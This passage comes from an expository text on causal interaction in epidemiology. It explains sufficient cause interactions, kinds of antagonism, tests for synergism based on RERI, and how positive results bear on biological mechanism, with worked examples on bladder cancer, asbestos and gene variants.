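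The "or" types do qualify if we ask about the *non-occurrence* of the outcome. A person in a burning building with two exits survives if either exit is open, so survival follows an "or" pattern. Death follows an "and" pattern because it requires both exits to be blocked. Similarly, Eva stays well only if she does not smoke and has the fast enzyme, so the two absences form a sufficient cause interaction for staying well. "Exactly one cause" and "both causes or neither" qualify for some pair whether we ask about the outcome or its non-occurrence. All ten interdependent types therefore qualify for at least one of the two.

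### When the outcome needs both causes and nothing else will do

The theorem places no condition on D00. For example, suppose a patient will die of a blood clot unless he takes a blood thinner. Either of two drugs alone would keep him alive, but together they would cause a fatal bleed. With death as the outcome, D11 = 1, D10 = D01 = 0 and D00 = 1. The two drugs form a sufficient cause interaction because the fatal bleed needs both, even though taking both leaves him no worse off than taking neither.

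Ada, by contrast, would fall ill only with both causes. VanderWeele and Richardson call this a *singular interaction*. In their general definition, a minimal sufficient cause is singular if it is the only one that some person has. The patient with the clot has two, the presence of both drugs and the absence of both, so his case is not a singular interaction. Every singular interaction is a sufficient cause interaction, but his case shows that the reverse is not true.

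When both causes are genetic, geneticists call Ada's pattern *compositional epistasis*, which means that the absence of one genetic factor masks the effect of the other. The clot patient's case has no such masking, because the first drug saves his life when the second is absent.

Defining the outcome more exactly sometimes removes the difference. If we count only deaths from bleeding, the patient has D00 = 0 and is of Ada's type. He had the "both causes or neither" pattern because "death" covered two different events. A study that uses a broad outcome, such as death from any cause, is more likely to include people with this pattern.

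The difference also disappears if at least one of the causes has a monotonic effect, meaning that it never prevents the outcome in anyone, whether or not the other cause is present. Suppose smoking never prevents bladder cancer. Then anyone who would get cancer with neither cause would also get it with smoking alone, so D00 = 1 implies D10 = 1. The theorem requires D10 = 0, so D00 must be 0 too. VanderWeele and Richardson prove more generally that the two kinds of interaction coincide if all the causes, or all but one, have positive monotonic effects.

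If neither cause ever prevents the outcome, only six of the 16 types are possible: those who always have the outcome, those who never have it, and the types "X1", "X2", "X1 and X2" and "X1 or X2". Of these, only Ada's type has a positive contrast. This is a strong assumption. A drug that saves a thousand people for each one it kills would violate it because, as VanderWeele and Richardson stress, the assumption has to hold for every individual, not just on average.

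### Three kinds of antagonism

In everyday use, two things are antagonistic if one counteracts the other. This fits Ada under the second coding, where the fast enzyme stops smoking from making her ill. It is tempting to conclude that antagonism is simply synergism with one of the causes recoded. VanderWeele and Knol (2011), in *Remarks on Antagonism*, include this among the forms of antagonism but distinguish two others:

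- *Synergism under recoding of an exposure.* Some mechanism for the outcome needs one cause and the absence of the other. Three response types show this: "X1 and not X2", "not X1 and X2" and "exactly one cause".
- *Synergism under recoding of the outcome.* Either cause alone leaves the person with the outcome, but both together prevent it. The types are "not X1 or not X2" and "exactly one cause".
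- *Competing response types.* Either cause would produce the outcome, and so would both together. This is Eva's type, "X1 or X2".

VanderWeele and Knol show that if the joint effect of two causes is less than additive, at least one of these three forms must be present. This is because the average contrast can be negative only if at least one person's contrast is negative. Only five of the 16 types in the table have a negative contrast, and all five appear in the list above.

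A negative contrast does not show which form is present, and the difference can matter to a patient. Suppose one drug makes the blood too acid and another makes it too alkaline. Either drug alone might kill a patient whom a careful combination would not harm. This patient's type is "exactly one cause", so adding the second drug to the first would protect him. If he were of Eva's type, adding the second drug would not protect him, because either drug would kill him and so would both together. A doctor who took a negative contrast to mean that the drugs counteract each other could make a serious mistake.

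Antagonism in Miettinen's sense also doesn't always go with a negative contrast. Suppose that X1 is a medicine that prevents a disease, and X2 is a food that stops the medicine from working. A person who avoids the disease only if they take the medicine without the food is of the type "not X1 or X2". The food blocks the effect that the medicine has alone, which is antagonism on Miettinen's definition, but the person's contrast is +1.

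Researchers sometimes recode preventive factors as risk factors because a common measure of interaction, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), was meant for causes that raise risk. RERI is the additive contrast divided by the risk with neither cause. Knol, VanderWeele and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating measures of interaction on an additive scale for preventive exposures*, warn that RERI and related measures are problematic for preventive factors unless researchers recode them first. Recoding changes the sign of RERI, and it also changes the size because the reference group is different. In the earlier example with risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, RERI is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. If we recode the second cause as its absence, the reference risk becomes 0.25 and RERI becomes −0.05 ÷ 0.25 = −0.2.

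### Should all ten types count as synergism?

One argument for a broad concept of synergism is that in all ten interdependent types, the effect of one cause depends on the other under any coding. The broad concept also connects directly to data, since a nonzero contrast is enough to show that at least one of the ten types is present.

The main difficulty is Eva's type, because it would be odd to say that smoking and the slow variant work together to make her ill when either would do so without the other. Howard and Webster explain that epidemiologists nevertheless classify her type as interdependent because each cause affects whether she becomes ill only if the other is absent. They accept this logic but say that toxicologists would not find the conclusion biologically informative.

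Toxicologists support their view with a thought experiment called the *sham combination*, in which two supposedly different exposures are really doses of the same substance. For example, the exposures could be two identical tablets of a poison, either of which alone would kill a particular person. In the epidemiologist's table, this person is of Eva's type, so the tablets are antagonistic. A toxicologist would reply that both tablets are the same substance, and a substance can't interact with itself.

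The thought experiment is a good objection to drawing biological conclusions from the "or" pattern, but it applies to the "and" pattern too. A person who would die only after taking both tablets is of Ada's type. By the theorem, the two tablets belong to the same sufficient cause, which is correct because the death needed both. The tablets could still contain the same substance and act on the body in the same way. Limiting synergism to the "and" types therefore ensures only that the outcome needs both causes, which doesn't answer the toxicologist's objection.

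How we interpret a set of risks depends on which definition we use. In the earlier example, the risk is 0.10 with neither cause, 0.20 with the first alone and 0.25 with the second alone. If neither cause ever prevents the outcome, 10 people in 100 would respond to the first cause alone and 15 to the second alone. If these are all different people, and nobody needs both causes, then p11 is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. If the 10 are all among the 15, p11 is only 0.25. Miettinen therefore holds that a range of joint effects is consistent with independence, and that even a very large study can't establish independence unless we know how far the two susceptibilities overlap. On Greenland and Poole's criterion, only 0.35 is consistent with independence, because people who respond to either cause alone are of Eva's type, which they count as interdependent. A joint risk of 0.30 would therefore show interdependence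 on their view, but not necessarily on Miettinen's. The joint risk in the example, 0.40, is above the whole range, so on either view some people needed both causes.

The main question is whether presence and absence should be interchangeable. If they should, a concept that applies to Ada under one coding of her gene but not under another is hard to justify. This objection is reasonable for NAT2, since neither form of the enzyme is the absence of the other. It is less convincing for smoking, because smoking brings chemicals into the body and not smoking does not. Miettinen thought that inferences about mechanism might require sharp distinctions between causal and preventive factors. For example, a researcher looking for the chemical that damages the bladder does need to know which exposure supplies it.

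The narrower concept is closer to what Rothman meant because, by the theorem, its patterns guarantee a shared mechanism. "Interdependence" is a better word for all ten types, since it does not suggest that the causes act together. Anyone who uses "synergism" in the narrower sense has to name both the pair and the outcome. For example, smoking and the slow variant are not synergistic in making Eva ill, but not smoking and the fast enzyme are synergistic in keeping her well.

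We can decide whether people should be exposed to both causes without settling any of this. As Miettinen points out, it is enough to know the risk under each combination of exposures.

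## Inequalities that detect synergism in data

By the theorem on sufficient cause interactions, if even one person has D11 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0, then some mechanism needs both causes. Nobody can observe all three outcomes in the same person, but we can still use the four risks to prove that such a person exists. To do this, we find a quantity that is positive only for people with this pattern and average it over the population. If the average is positive, the quantity must be positive for at least one person, and that person has the pattern.

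### Three tests

Consider D11 − D10 − D01. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so this quantity is positive only if D11 = 1 and the other two are 0, which is exactly the pattern. Its average over the population is p11 − p10 − p01. Therefore, if

p11 − p10 − p01 > 0,

at least one person has the pattern and the two causes form a sufficient cause interaction. We can call this the *general test*, because it assumes nothing about which response types exist. The risk with both causes has to exceed the sum of the two single risks.

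The *monotonic test* uses the ordinary additive contrast. If neither cause ever prevents the outcome, Ada's type is the only one left with a positive contrast (1) and Eva's the only one with a negative contrast (−1). Averaging gives

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = (share of people like Ada) − (share of people like Eva).

A positive contrast therefore means that some people are like Ada. This is the older test, which appears in Rothman and Greenland's 1998 textbook. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived tests from potential outcomes and showed that assuming monotonic effects makes them more powerful.

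The *singular test* subtracts D00 as well. The quantity D11 − D10 − D01 − D00 is 1 for Ada's type and 0 or less for the other 15, so

p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 > 0

proves that someone would have the outcome only with both causes. For two genes, this is a test for compositional epistasis. VanderWeele and Richardson remark that some of the genetics literature seemed to suggest that no such test existed. The singular test is unnecessary if at least one of the causes is monotonic, because the general test then already proves a singular interaction.

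The left-hand sides of the three inequalities differ only by multiples of p00. Dividing by p00 turns each inequality into a threshold for RERI, the relative excess risk due to interaction. A linear regression gives the same conditions in another form. If the risk is

β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2,

then β0 is p00 and β12 is the additive contrast.

| Test | Assumption about response types | Condition on the risks | RERI | Regression |
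|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | p11 − p10 − p01 > 0 | above 1 | β12 > β0 |
| Monotonic | neither cause ever prevents the outcome | p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 > 0 | above 0 | β12 > 0 |
| Singular | none | p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 > 0 | above 2 | β12 > 2β0 |

If nobody falls ill without at least one of the causes, p00 is zero and the three conditions on the risks are the same. The conditions differ more as the outcome becomes more common in people with neither cause, so it matters more whether we can assume monotonicity.

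### How many people need both causes

Suppose the risk is 0.02 with neither cause, 0.05 with the first alone, 0.06 with the second alone and 0.20 with both. Then

- the general test gives 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.09;
- the monotonic test gives 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11;
- the singular test gives 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07.

All three are positive. The risk ratios are 2.5, 3 and 10, so RERI is 10 − 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 5.5, well above 2.

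These numbers also set a minimum for how many people need both causes. In the general test, a person with the pattern contributes 1 to the average and everyone else contributes 0 or less, so the average can't exceed the share of people with the pattern. At least 9 people in 100 would therefore fall ill with both causes but not with either one alone. Since 20 in 100 fall ill when everyone has both causes, at least 9 of those 20 cases needed both. By the same reasoning, the singular test shows that at least 7 people in 100 are of Ada's type.

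If both causes are monotonic, the contrast is the share of people like Ada minus the share like Eva, so at least 11 in 100 are like Ada. The 6 in 100 who would fall ill with the second cause alone would also fall ill with both, but they don't need the first cause, so at most 14 of the 20 are like Ada. The exact number depends on how many people would respond to either cause alone, which can't be calculated from the four risks.

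The risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 from the earlier example have a contrast of 0.05, so they pass the monotonic test. But they fail the general test, because 0.40 is less than 0.20 + 0.25. They therefore show synergism only if neither cause can prevent the outcome in anyone.

### False positives and misses

The monotonic test can give a false positive if a cause sometimes prevents the outcome. Consider people with D00 = D10 = D11 = 1 and D01 = 0. They fall ill unless they have only the second cause, so the second cause protects them and the first cancels the protection. Their contrast is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1, although they don't need both causes to fall ill.

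In a population made up only of such people, the mistake would be easy to spot, because the second cause on its own would lower the risk from 1 to 0. In a mixed population it may be invisible. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 10 are of this type, 10 fall ill whenever they have the first cause, 20 fall ill whenever they have the second, and 60 never fall ill. The risks are then

p00 = 0.10, p10 = 0.20, p01 = 0.20, p11 = 0.40.

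Each cause raises the risk whether or not the other is present, so the figures show no sign of a protective effect. The contrast is 0.10 and the monotonic test is positive, but nobody in the population needs both causes for the outcome to occur. The general test gives exactly zero, so it does not falsely indicate synergism.

So we can't establish monotonicity by showing that both causes raise the average risk. We have to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the causes work. It is reasonable for smoking and bladder cancer, but less certain for the slow variant of NAT2. In the invented biology behind Ben's case, the fast enzyme turned a chemical in smoke into a carcinogen, so the slow variant would protect some smokers.

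The tests can also miss synergism, even when it is very common. All three give zero for the earlier population with equal numbers of people like Ada and people like Eva, although half of those people need both causes.

VanderWeele and Richardson state that, without further assumptions, no test based on the four risks can detect synergism in more cases than the general test does. Whenever p11 is no greater than p10 + p01, a population in which nobody needs both causes for the outcome could have exactly the same four risks.

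The general test is also useless for very common outcomes. If each cause alone gives a risk above one half, p11 would have to be greater than 1. This matters for protective factors, where the outcome of interest is staying well. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, reanalysed seven trials of statins and blood pressure drugs with 27,020 participants. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was about 4.1 per cent with neither treatment, 3.9 and 3.3 per cent with one of them, and 2.7 per cent with both. In terms of staying free of such an event, the contrast is

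0.973 − 0.961 − 0.967 + 0.959 = 0.004.

If neither treatment ever causes an event, this suggests that at least 4 people in 1,000 need both treatments to avoid one. Without that assumption, we have to drop the last term, and the result is −0.955. So only the monotonic test can detect synergism in preventing a rare event.

### Confounders and sample size

The tests require the risks that would result from setting the causes, so a study has to deal with confounding of both causes. If measured variables such as age and occupation are enough to remove the confounding, we can apply each test among people with the same values of those variables. VanderWeele and Richardson show that a positive result for any one set of values is enough to establish synergism, because the averaging argument also holds within a subgroup.

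Averaging the risks over the whole population first, as in the earlier example of dye workers, uses more data but may hide an interaction that exists in only one subgroup. Testing every subgroup means working with smaller groups, and some may pass the test by chance.

Researchers can compare the averages with a form of t-test when there are only a few categories, but they need a regression model or weighting when there are many confounders. Weighting counts each person in inverse proportion to the probability that someone with the same confounders would have their combination of causes. For example, if dye workers are more likely than others to smoke, each dye worker who smokes counts for less, so dye workers are no longer overrepresented in the smoking group.

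Many studies use a regression for risk ratios or odds ratios instead of a linear one. If the coefficients are b1 and b2 for the two causes and b3 for their product, Nova and colleagues compute the additive measure from

RERI = exp(b1 + b2 + b3) − exp(b1) − exp(b2) + 1,

with the sign reversed for protective factors. It would be a mistake to look only at b3. If b3 is zero, the risk ratios multiply and the formula reduces to

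RERI = (RR10 − 1) × (RR01 − 1),

where RR10 and RR01 are the risk ratios for each cause alone. With risk ratios of 2.5 and 3, RERI is 1.5 × 2 = 3. A study may therefore find no interaction at all on the multiplicative scale and still pass all three tests for synergism.

Estimates of RERI tend to be imprecise because they combine the errors in several estimated risks. In the trials of statins and blood pressure drugs, the estimated RERI was 0.092, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.116 to 0.340. Even 27,020 participants were too few to show whether the true value differed from zero.

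Nova and colleagues also simulated cohort studies of two protective factors to find out how many participants a study needs. When the interaction removed a further 10 per cent of the baseline risk, 30,000 participants were too few for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. When it removed 25 per cent, 30,000 were enough at a baseline risk of 5 per cent, and 15,000 at a baseline risk of 25 per cent. When it removed 41 per cent, 15,000 and 5,000 were enough at those same baseline risks. The simulations tested only whether the contrast differed from zero, which is a weaker requirement than those of the general and singular tests.

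### Smoking, NAT2 and NAT1

VanderWeele and Richardson apply their tests to a case-control study of bladder cancer that Taylor and colleagues published in 1998. It included 215 people with the disease and 191 without. As well as smoking and NAT2, the study recorded whether people carried the *10 variant of the related gene NAT1.

| Smoker | Slow NAT2 | NAT1 *10 | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
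|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 8 | 16 | 1.1 (0.3 to 3.9) |
| no | yes | no | 16 | 31 | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.5) |
| no | yes | yes | 6 | 10 | 1.3 (0.3 to 5.3) |
| yes | no | no | 42 | 32 | 2.8 (1.1 to 8.3) |
| yes | no | yes | 41 | 26 | 3.4 (1.2 to 10.1) |
| yes | yes | no | 61 | 51 | 2.6 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| yes | yes | yes | 35 | 12 | 6.3 (2.0 to 20.3) |

A case-control study can't measure risks directly, because the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to recruit. But it can measure odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when the disease is rare. The RERI tests still work because their thresholds depend only on ratios.

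If we ignore NAT1 and pool the counts, the odds ratio is about 3.0 for smoking alone, 1.1 for the slow variant alone and 3.2 for both. RERI is 0.08, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 1.7. We can't tell from these data whether smoking and the slow variant are synergistic, even if we assume that both are monotonic. Among carriers of *10, RERI is about 2.5, which is above all three thresholds, but the interval runs from about −2 to 7. Among non-carriers, RERI is −0.4.

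VanderWeele and Richardson ask instead whether some mechanism needs all three factors. The reasoning is the same as for two. If someone would fall ill with all three but not with any two of them, every set of sufficient causes that fits must include one with all three. The general test therefore subtracts the risks for the three pairs from the risk for all three factors. In odds ratios, this is

6.3 − 2.6 − 3.4 − 1.3 = −1.0.

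The test is stricter than it needs to be if some of the factors are monotonic. For example, suppose smoking and the slow variant never prevent the disease. Someone who would fall ill from NAT1 *10 alone would then also fall ill from *10 with smoking and from *10 with the slow variant, so the formula subtracts this person twice. Adding back the odds ratio for *10 alone corrects this. If all three factors are monotonic, we can add back the odds ratios for any two of the single factors. This gives three versions of the test, and passing any one of them is enough.

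| Factors assumed to be monotonic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.99 | −5.86 to 3.88 |
| smoking, slow NAT2 | 0.09 | −4.77 to 4.96 |
| smoking, NAT1 *10 | 0.13 | −4.69 to 4.95 |
| slow NAT2, NAT1 *10 | 1.86 | −3.41 to 7.12 |
| all three (first version) | 1.21 | −3.83 to 6.26 |
| all three (second version) | 2.93 | −2.85 to 8.72 |
| all three (third version) | 2.97 | −2.80 to 8.74 |

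The estimate is positive if we assume that at least two factors are monotonic and negative if we assume nothing about monotonicity, but every interval extends well to both sides of zero. VanderWeele and Richardson conclude that the sample is too small. Much of the uncertainty comes from the group with none of the factors, which has only 19 people and is the reference group for every odds ratio in the study.

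### Rothman's synergy index

Rothman measured synergism by the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects:

S = (RR11 − 1) / ((RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)).

With risk ratios of 2.5, 3 and 10, the index S is 9 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.6. If each cause raises the risk, S is above 1 exactly when RERI is above 0, so testing for S above 1 is equivalent to the monotonic test. A value above 1 shows that someone needs both causes to get the outcome, but this conclusion requires that neither cause ever prevents it.

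A large S does not make up for a lack of monotonicity. Suppose each cause alone has a risk ratio of 1.1 and both together have a risk ratio of 1.8. S is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, but RERI is only 0.6, so the general test fails.

La Torre and D'Urso (2026), in *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation*, extend the index to three or more factors. The numerator is the excess risk ratio for people with all the factors. The denominator is the sum of the excess risk ratios for every group with some but not all of the factors, or six groups when there are three factors. They apply the index to age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. For alcohol, smoking and family history, the index is 1.783, which they interpret as synergism. When high cholesterol replaces family history, the index is 0.756, and they conclude that the joint effect does not exceed additivity.

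That conclusion does not follow, because the denominator counts each factor several times. Suppose that each of three factors adds exactly 1 to the risk ratio and there is no interaction. The ratios are 2 for each single factor, 3 for each pair and 4 for all three. The index is then

(4 − 1) / (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 − 6) = 1/3.

Exact additivity gives one third, not 1, so a value of 0.756 is no evidence against a joint effect that is more than additive.

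The result for family history has other problems. The odds ratio for all three factors is 77.6 and the odds ratios for the three pairs add up to 17.5, so the estimates pass the general three-factor test and no new index is needed. But the odds ratio is 26.6 for family history alone and only 2.7 for family history with alcohol. These figures imply that drinking would remove most of the risk in people with a family history, which is hard to believe and suggests that some of the groups were very small.

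La Torre and D'Urso also treat odds ratios as risk ratios on the grounds that the disease is rare. Even if the risk were only 1 per cent in people with none of the factors, an odds ratio of 77.6 would correspond to a risk ratio of about 44.

### An alternative to monotonicity

Lee replaces monotonicity with his assumption that rules out ties between mechanisms, which he calls "no redundancy". From it he derives a lower bound on the share of people in whom a mechanism that needs both causes becomes complete during the study:

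1 − (1 − p11) / ((1 − p10) × (1 − p01)),

or zero if the result is negative.

The formula is easiest to understand if the mechanisms arise independently. The chance of staying well is then the product of the chances of escaping each mechanism. With both causes present, every mechanism that doesn't need both could also act with one of them alone, so the chance of escaping all of these mechanisms is at least (1 − p10) × (1 − p01). If a smaller proportion of people stay well, a mechanism that needs both causes must account for the difference.

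With the risks of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20, the bound is 1 − 0.80 ÷ (0.95 × 0.94), or about 0.104. This is slightly higher than the 0.09 from the general test. For rare diseases, the two bounds are almost the same.

Lee applies the method to a cohort study of high blood pressure in 4,897 people. Among people under 40, the risk was 4.4 per cent for those with a body mass index below 25 and 11.0 per cent for those with a higher index. Among people 40 or older, it was 14.7 per cent with the lower index and 27.2 per cent with the higher.

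Whether the data show synergism depends on the assumption. The general test gives 0.015, which is well within the margin of error. The additive contrast is 0.059, with an interval from about 0.016 to 0.101, so the data pass the monotonic test. Lee's bound for the mechanism that needs both factors is 0.041, but its lower confidence limit is zero. He finds clear evidence of some kind of interaction if the mechanism may instead need the absence of one or both factors, where the bound is 0.083 with a lower limit of 0.034.

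However, the absence of ties doesn't seem to be enough to justify the formula. Suppose that 10 per cent of people respond only to the first cause, another 10 per cent respond only to the second, and nobody else falls ill. The risks are 0 with neither cause, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.20 with both. No one has two mechanisms, so ties can't occur, and no one needs both causes. Yet the formula gives 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.81, which implies that at least 1.2 per cent of people have a mechanism that needs both. It fails here because people who are susceptible to one mechanism are never susceptible to the other.

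A similar assumption lies behind a different definition of "no interaction". Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin (2020), in *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions*, start from the idea that two factors do not interact if they act through separate, independent pathways. The chances of staying well should then multiply:

1 − p11 = (1 − p10) × (1 − p01) / (1 − p00).

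When risks are small, this definition is close to additivity. For the risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, the expected joint risk is 0.089, compared with 0.09 under additivity. The difference is larger when risks are large. If the risks are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the expected joint risk is 0.75 instead of 1. On this definition, the population that is half like Ada and half like Eva does show an interaction, which all three tests missed. But so does a population in which half respond only to the first cause and half only to the second, even though nobody in it needs both causes.

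The choice of definition can affect a large share of the results. Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues compared two measures of interaction between yeast genes, one that adds growth rates and one that multiplies them. The measures gave different results for more than 44 per cent of the gene pairs that counted as interacting under at least one of them.

### Attributing an outcome that has already occurred

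A court may want to know whether a particular worker's lung cancer needed both his smoking and his exposure to asbestos. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for someone who had both exposures and has already fallen ill. It uses the same lung cancer risks from men in a Norwegian county as VanderWeele and Knol.

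If neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer, then by the same reasoning that gave 11 to 14 people in 100 in the worked example, between 3.00 and 3.55 per cent of the men would get lung cancer only with both exposures. Dividing by the 4.51 per cent risk among men with both exposures gives the proportion of their cases that required both, which is between 66.7 and 78.9 per cent.

Assuming monotonicity makes little difference here, because lung cancer is so rare in men with neither exposure. The general test gives 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67, or about 2.9 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 1.9 to 3.8. So even without the assumption, at least 64 per cent of the cases among men with both exposures would not have occurred with either exposure alone. These data, unlike those from the bladder cancer study, give a clear positive result, provided that confounding does not explain it.

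To get a single figure instead of a range, we would need to know how many men would have developed cancer from either exposure alone. Luo and colleagues propose estimating this from a second outcome, such as body weight. They assume that body weight follows a bell curve within each response type, and that the curves have different centres or widths. The weights of patients with both exposures would then be a mixture of these curves, and the size of each curve would give the share of each type.

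The method puts the share of these patients who needed both exposures at 71.01 per cent. But the study had not recorded body weight, so Luo and colleagues simulated it. The figure therefore illustrates the method and is not evidence about asbestos. With a real second outcome, the estimate would depend on whether the curves had the assumed shape, which is hard to check when the patients' types are unknown.

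Luo and colleagues then divide responsibility between a tobacco company and an asbestos company. They split responsibility equally for cases that needed both exposures and for cases that either exposure would have caused. By the shares in their table, smoking gets 51.84 per cent of the responsibility and asbestos gets 45.52 per cent, although the text of their example swaps the two figures.

The equal split is a convention, because cases that need both causes have no true shares, as with the yellow shanks in fowl. A court might have good reasons to divide the compensation equally, but those reasons would not come from the potential outcomes.

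## What a positive test says about mechanism

Unless confounding explains the Norwegian lung cancer figures, at least 64 per cent of the cases among men with both exposures would not have occurred with either exposure alone. This doesn't tell us what smoke and asbestos do inside a lung. To draw a conclusion about mechanism from the four risks, we need a further assumption that we can't confirm from the risks themselves.

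### From four risks to a mechanism

VanderWeele and Richardson define a mechanism very broadly, as something that is either active or inactive in a person under each setting of the causes. A *generative*, or producing, mechanism brings about the outcome whenever it is active. A *preventive*, or blocking, mechanism stops the outcome from occurring whenever it is active. With these definitions, the inference has four steps:

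1. The risk with both causes is greater than the sum of the two single risks.
2. Therefore at least one person has D11 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0.
3. The outcome never occurs unless some producing mechanism is active.
4. Therefore, in that person, some mechanism is active with both causes and inactive when exactly one of them is missing.

The general test takes us from 1 to 2. The argument from 2 and 3 to 4 follows the proof of the theorem on sufficient cause interactions. Some mechanism that produces the outcome must be active when both causes are present. It can't also be active when just one is present, because the person would then have the outcome in that setting too. If the person is of Ada's type, D00 is also 0, so the mechanism is active only when both causes are present.

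Step 3 is the extra assumption. VanderWeele and Richardson call a set of producing mechanisms *exhaustive* if it accounts for every occurrence of the outcome. VanderWeele and Robins (2009) say they assume something similar whenever they interpret their results, but they state the theorems themselves in terms of sufficient causes, which they can define precisely.

A cautious researcher can stop at step 2. On what VanderWeele and Richardson call the descriptive interpretation, a set of sufficient causes is only a compact way of writing down potential outcomes. They ask what sufficient causes add, since the potential outcomes already specify what would happen under every setting of the causes. The descriptive interpretation is enough for a doctor advising a smoker to avoid asbestos, but a chemist looking for a drug that interrupts the process needs the mechanistic one, and therefore step 3.

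### Two proteins that block the outcome

VanderWeele and Richardson give an example in which step 3 fails. Two genes each make a protein, and each gene has a variant that does not make its protein. Either protein alone can block a certain trait.

| Variant of gene 1 | Variant of gene 2 | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | absent | absent | yes |
| yes | no | absent | present | no |
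| no | yes | present | absent | no |
| no | no | present | present | no |

Let M1 and M2 equal 1 when the proteins are present. Then M1 = 1 − x1 and M2 = 1 − x2, and the trait follows

D = (1 − M1) × (1 − M2) = x1 × x2.

(The formulas in the paper swap "and" with "or", but its verbal description gives this result.) Everyone is of Ada's type, so the population passes all three tests by the widest possible margin. But both proteins are blocking mechanisms, and the trait occurs when neither is active, so there is no producing mechanism.

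A car parked on a hill with its handbrake on and a wedge under one wheel behaves the same way. It rolls away only if someone both releases the brake and removes the wedge, although neither the brake nor the wedge acts on the other.

Step 3 does hold if we count "gravity acting on an unrestrained car" as a mechanism, because it is active only when both restraints are gone. Rothman's model allows this, since an absence can be a component of a sufficient cause, like the missing handrail on the icy path. The two variants are therefore synergistic in his sense. But a biochemist who took the positive test as a sign that the two gene products bind to each other, or work on the same molecule, could waste years looking for a connection that isn't there.

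The two mechanisms are easier to see as separate if we ask why the trait is absent. Each protein is then a mechanism that produces the trait's absence, and each depends on only one gene. This is an "or" pattern with two independent mechanisms.

### One protein made when the variants match

In another of VanderWeele and Richardson's examples, step 3 holds but the result is still easy to misread. A person inherits one copy of a gene from each parent. Let X1 = 1 if the copy from the mother is a variant, and X2 = 1 if the copy from the father is. The body makes a certain protein only if both copies are variants or neither is, and a trait occurs whenever the protein is present.

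The potential outcomes are D11 = D00 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0. The general test gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and step 4 is correct because the protein is present with both variants and absent with exactly one. But the mechanism doesn't need both variants, since the protein is also present with neither.

Formally, the trait has two sufficient causes, "both variants" and "neither variant". VanderWeele and Richardson call a set of sufficient causes *structural* if each one corresponds to a separate mechanism. This set is not structural because there is only one protein, and nobody could disable one sufficient cause while leaving the other intact. The patient with the blood clot had the same potential outcomes, but his two sufficient causes were separate mechanisms, a clot and a bleed. We know this from medicine and could not have inferred it from the four outcomes.

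The singular test is not misleading here, since it gives 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The conclusions we can draw therefore depend on both the test and the assumption.

| Assumption about mechanisms | If the general test is positive | If the singular test is positive |
|---|---|---|
| none | someone has the outcome with both causes but not with exactly one | someone has the outcome only with both causes |
| producing mechanisms account for every occurrence | some mechanism is active with both causes and inactive with exactly one | some mechanism, in at least one person, is active only with both causes |
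| some set of sufficient causes is structural | some mechanism is active only with both causes | some mechanism is active only with both causes |

If at least one cause is monotonic, a positive general test supports the conclusions in the last column as well.

### Adding a third cause to the list

A sufficient cause interaction is always relative to a list of causes. In the earlier example, smoking and the slow variant together made a chemical build up in the bladder, and the interaction disappeared once we added the build-up to the list. We can now check this against the theorem.

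X3 stands for the build-up. Unless someone sets it directly, X3 is 1 exactly when X1 and X2 are both 1. The outcome always equals X3, even when someone sets X3 directly.

| X1 | X2 | X3 if left alone | Outcome if X3 is left alone | Outcome if X3 is set to 0 | Outcome if X3 is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

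With only smoking and the gene on the list, the fourth column applies, and it shows Ada's pattern. With all three causes on the list, X1 and X2 interact only if the pattern appears at some fixed value of X3. It doesn't appear, because the values within each of the last two columns never change, so X1 and X2 don't interact. A single sufficient cause, X3, accounts for every case.

Smoking and the gene still work together, but on the build-up rather than on the cancer. They form a sufficient cause interaction for X3.

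Suppose instead that X3 stands for aromatic amines in the body, which smoking supplies regardless of the gene, and that cancer occurs when the amines are present and the enzyme is slow. Smoking makes no difference once we fix the amines, so smoking and the gene again stop interacting, but the amines and the gene now form a sufficient cause interaction for cancer. Someone who could set the intermediate directly could therefore find out whether the two causes combine before it or after it. Setting it is difficult in a patient but routine in a neural network, where the intermediate is a hidden unit.

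By contrast, the interaction remains if we add a cause that neither smoking nor the gene influences, such as dye work. Ada doesn't work with dyes, but the interaction remains even if dye work alone would have made her ill, because VanderWeele and Richardson's theorem requires the pattern at only one value of the added cause.

A positive result therefore still holds if further independent causes are discovered, which is reassuring because most diseases have many that nobody knows about. But it may not hold under a finer description of how the original causes work. If a list of causes included intermediates on every path from smoking and the gene to the cancer, fixing them all would leave the original pair with no effect and hence no interaction. Any claim that two causes are synergistic therefore depends on the level of detail, and two researchers can disagree about it simply because they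 work at different levels.

### Sufficient causes in a causal graph

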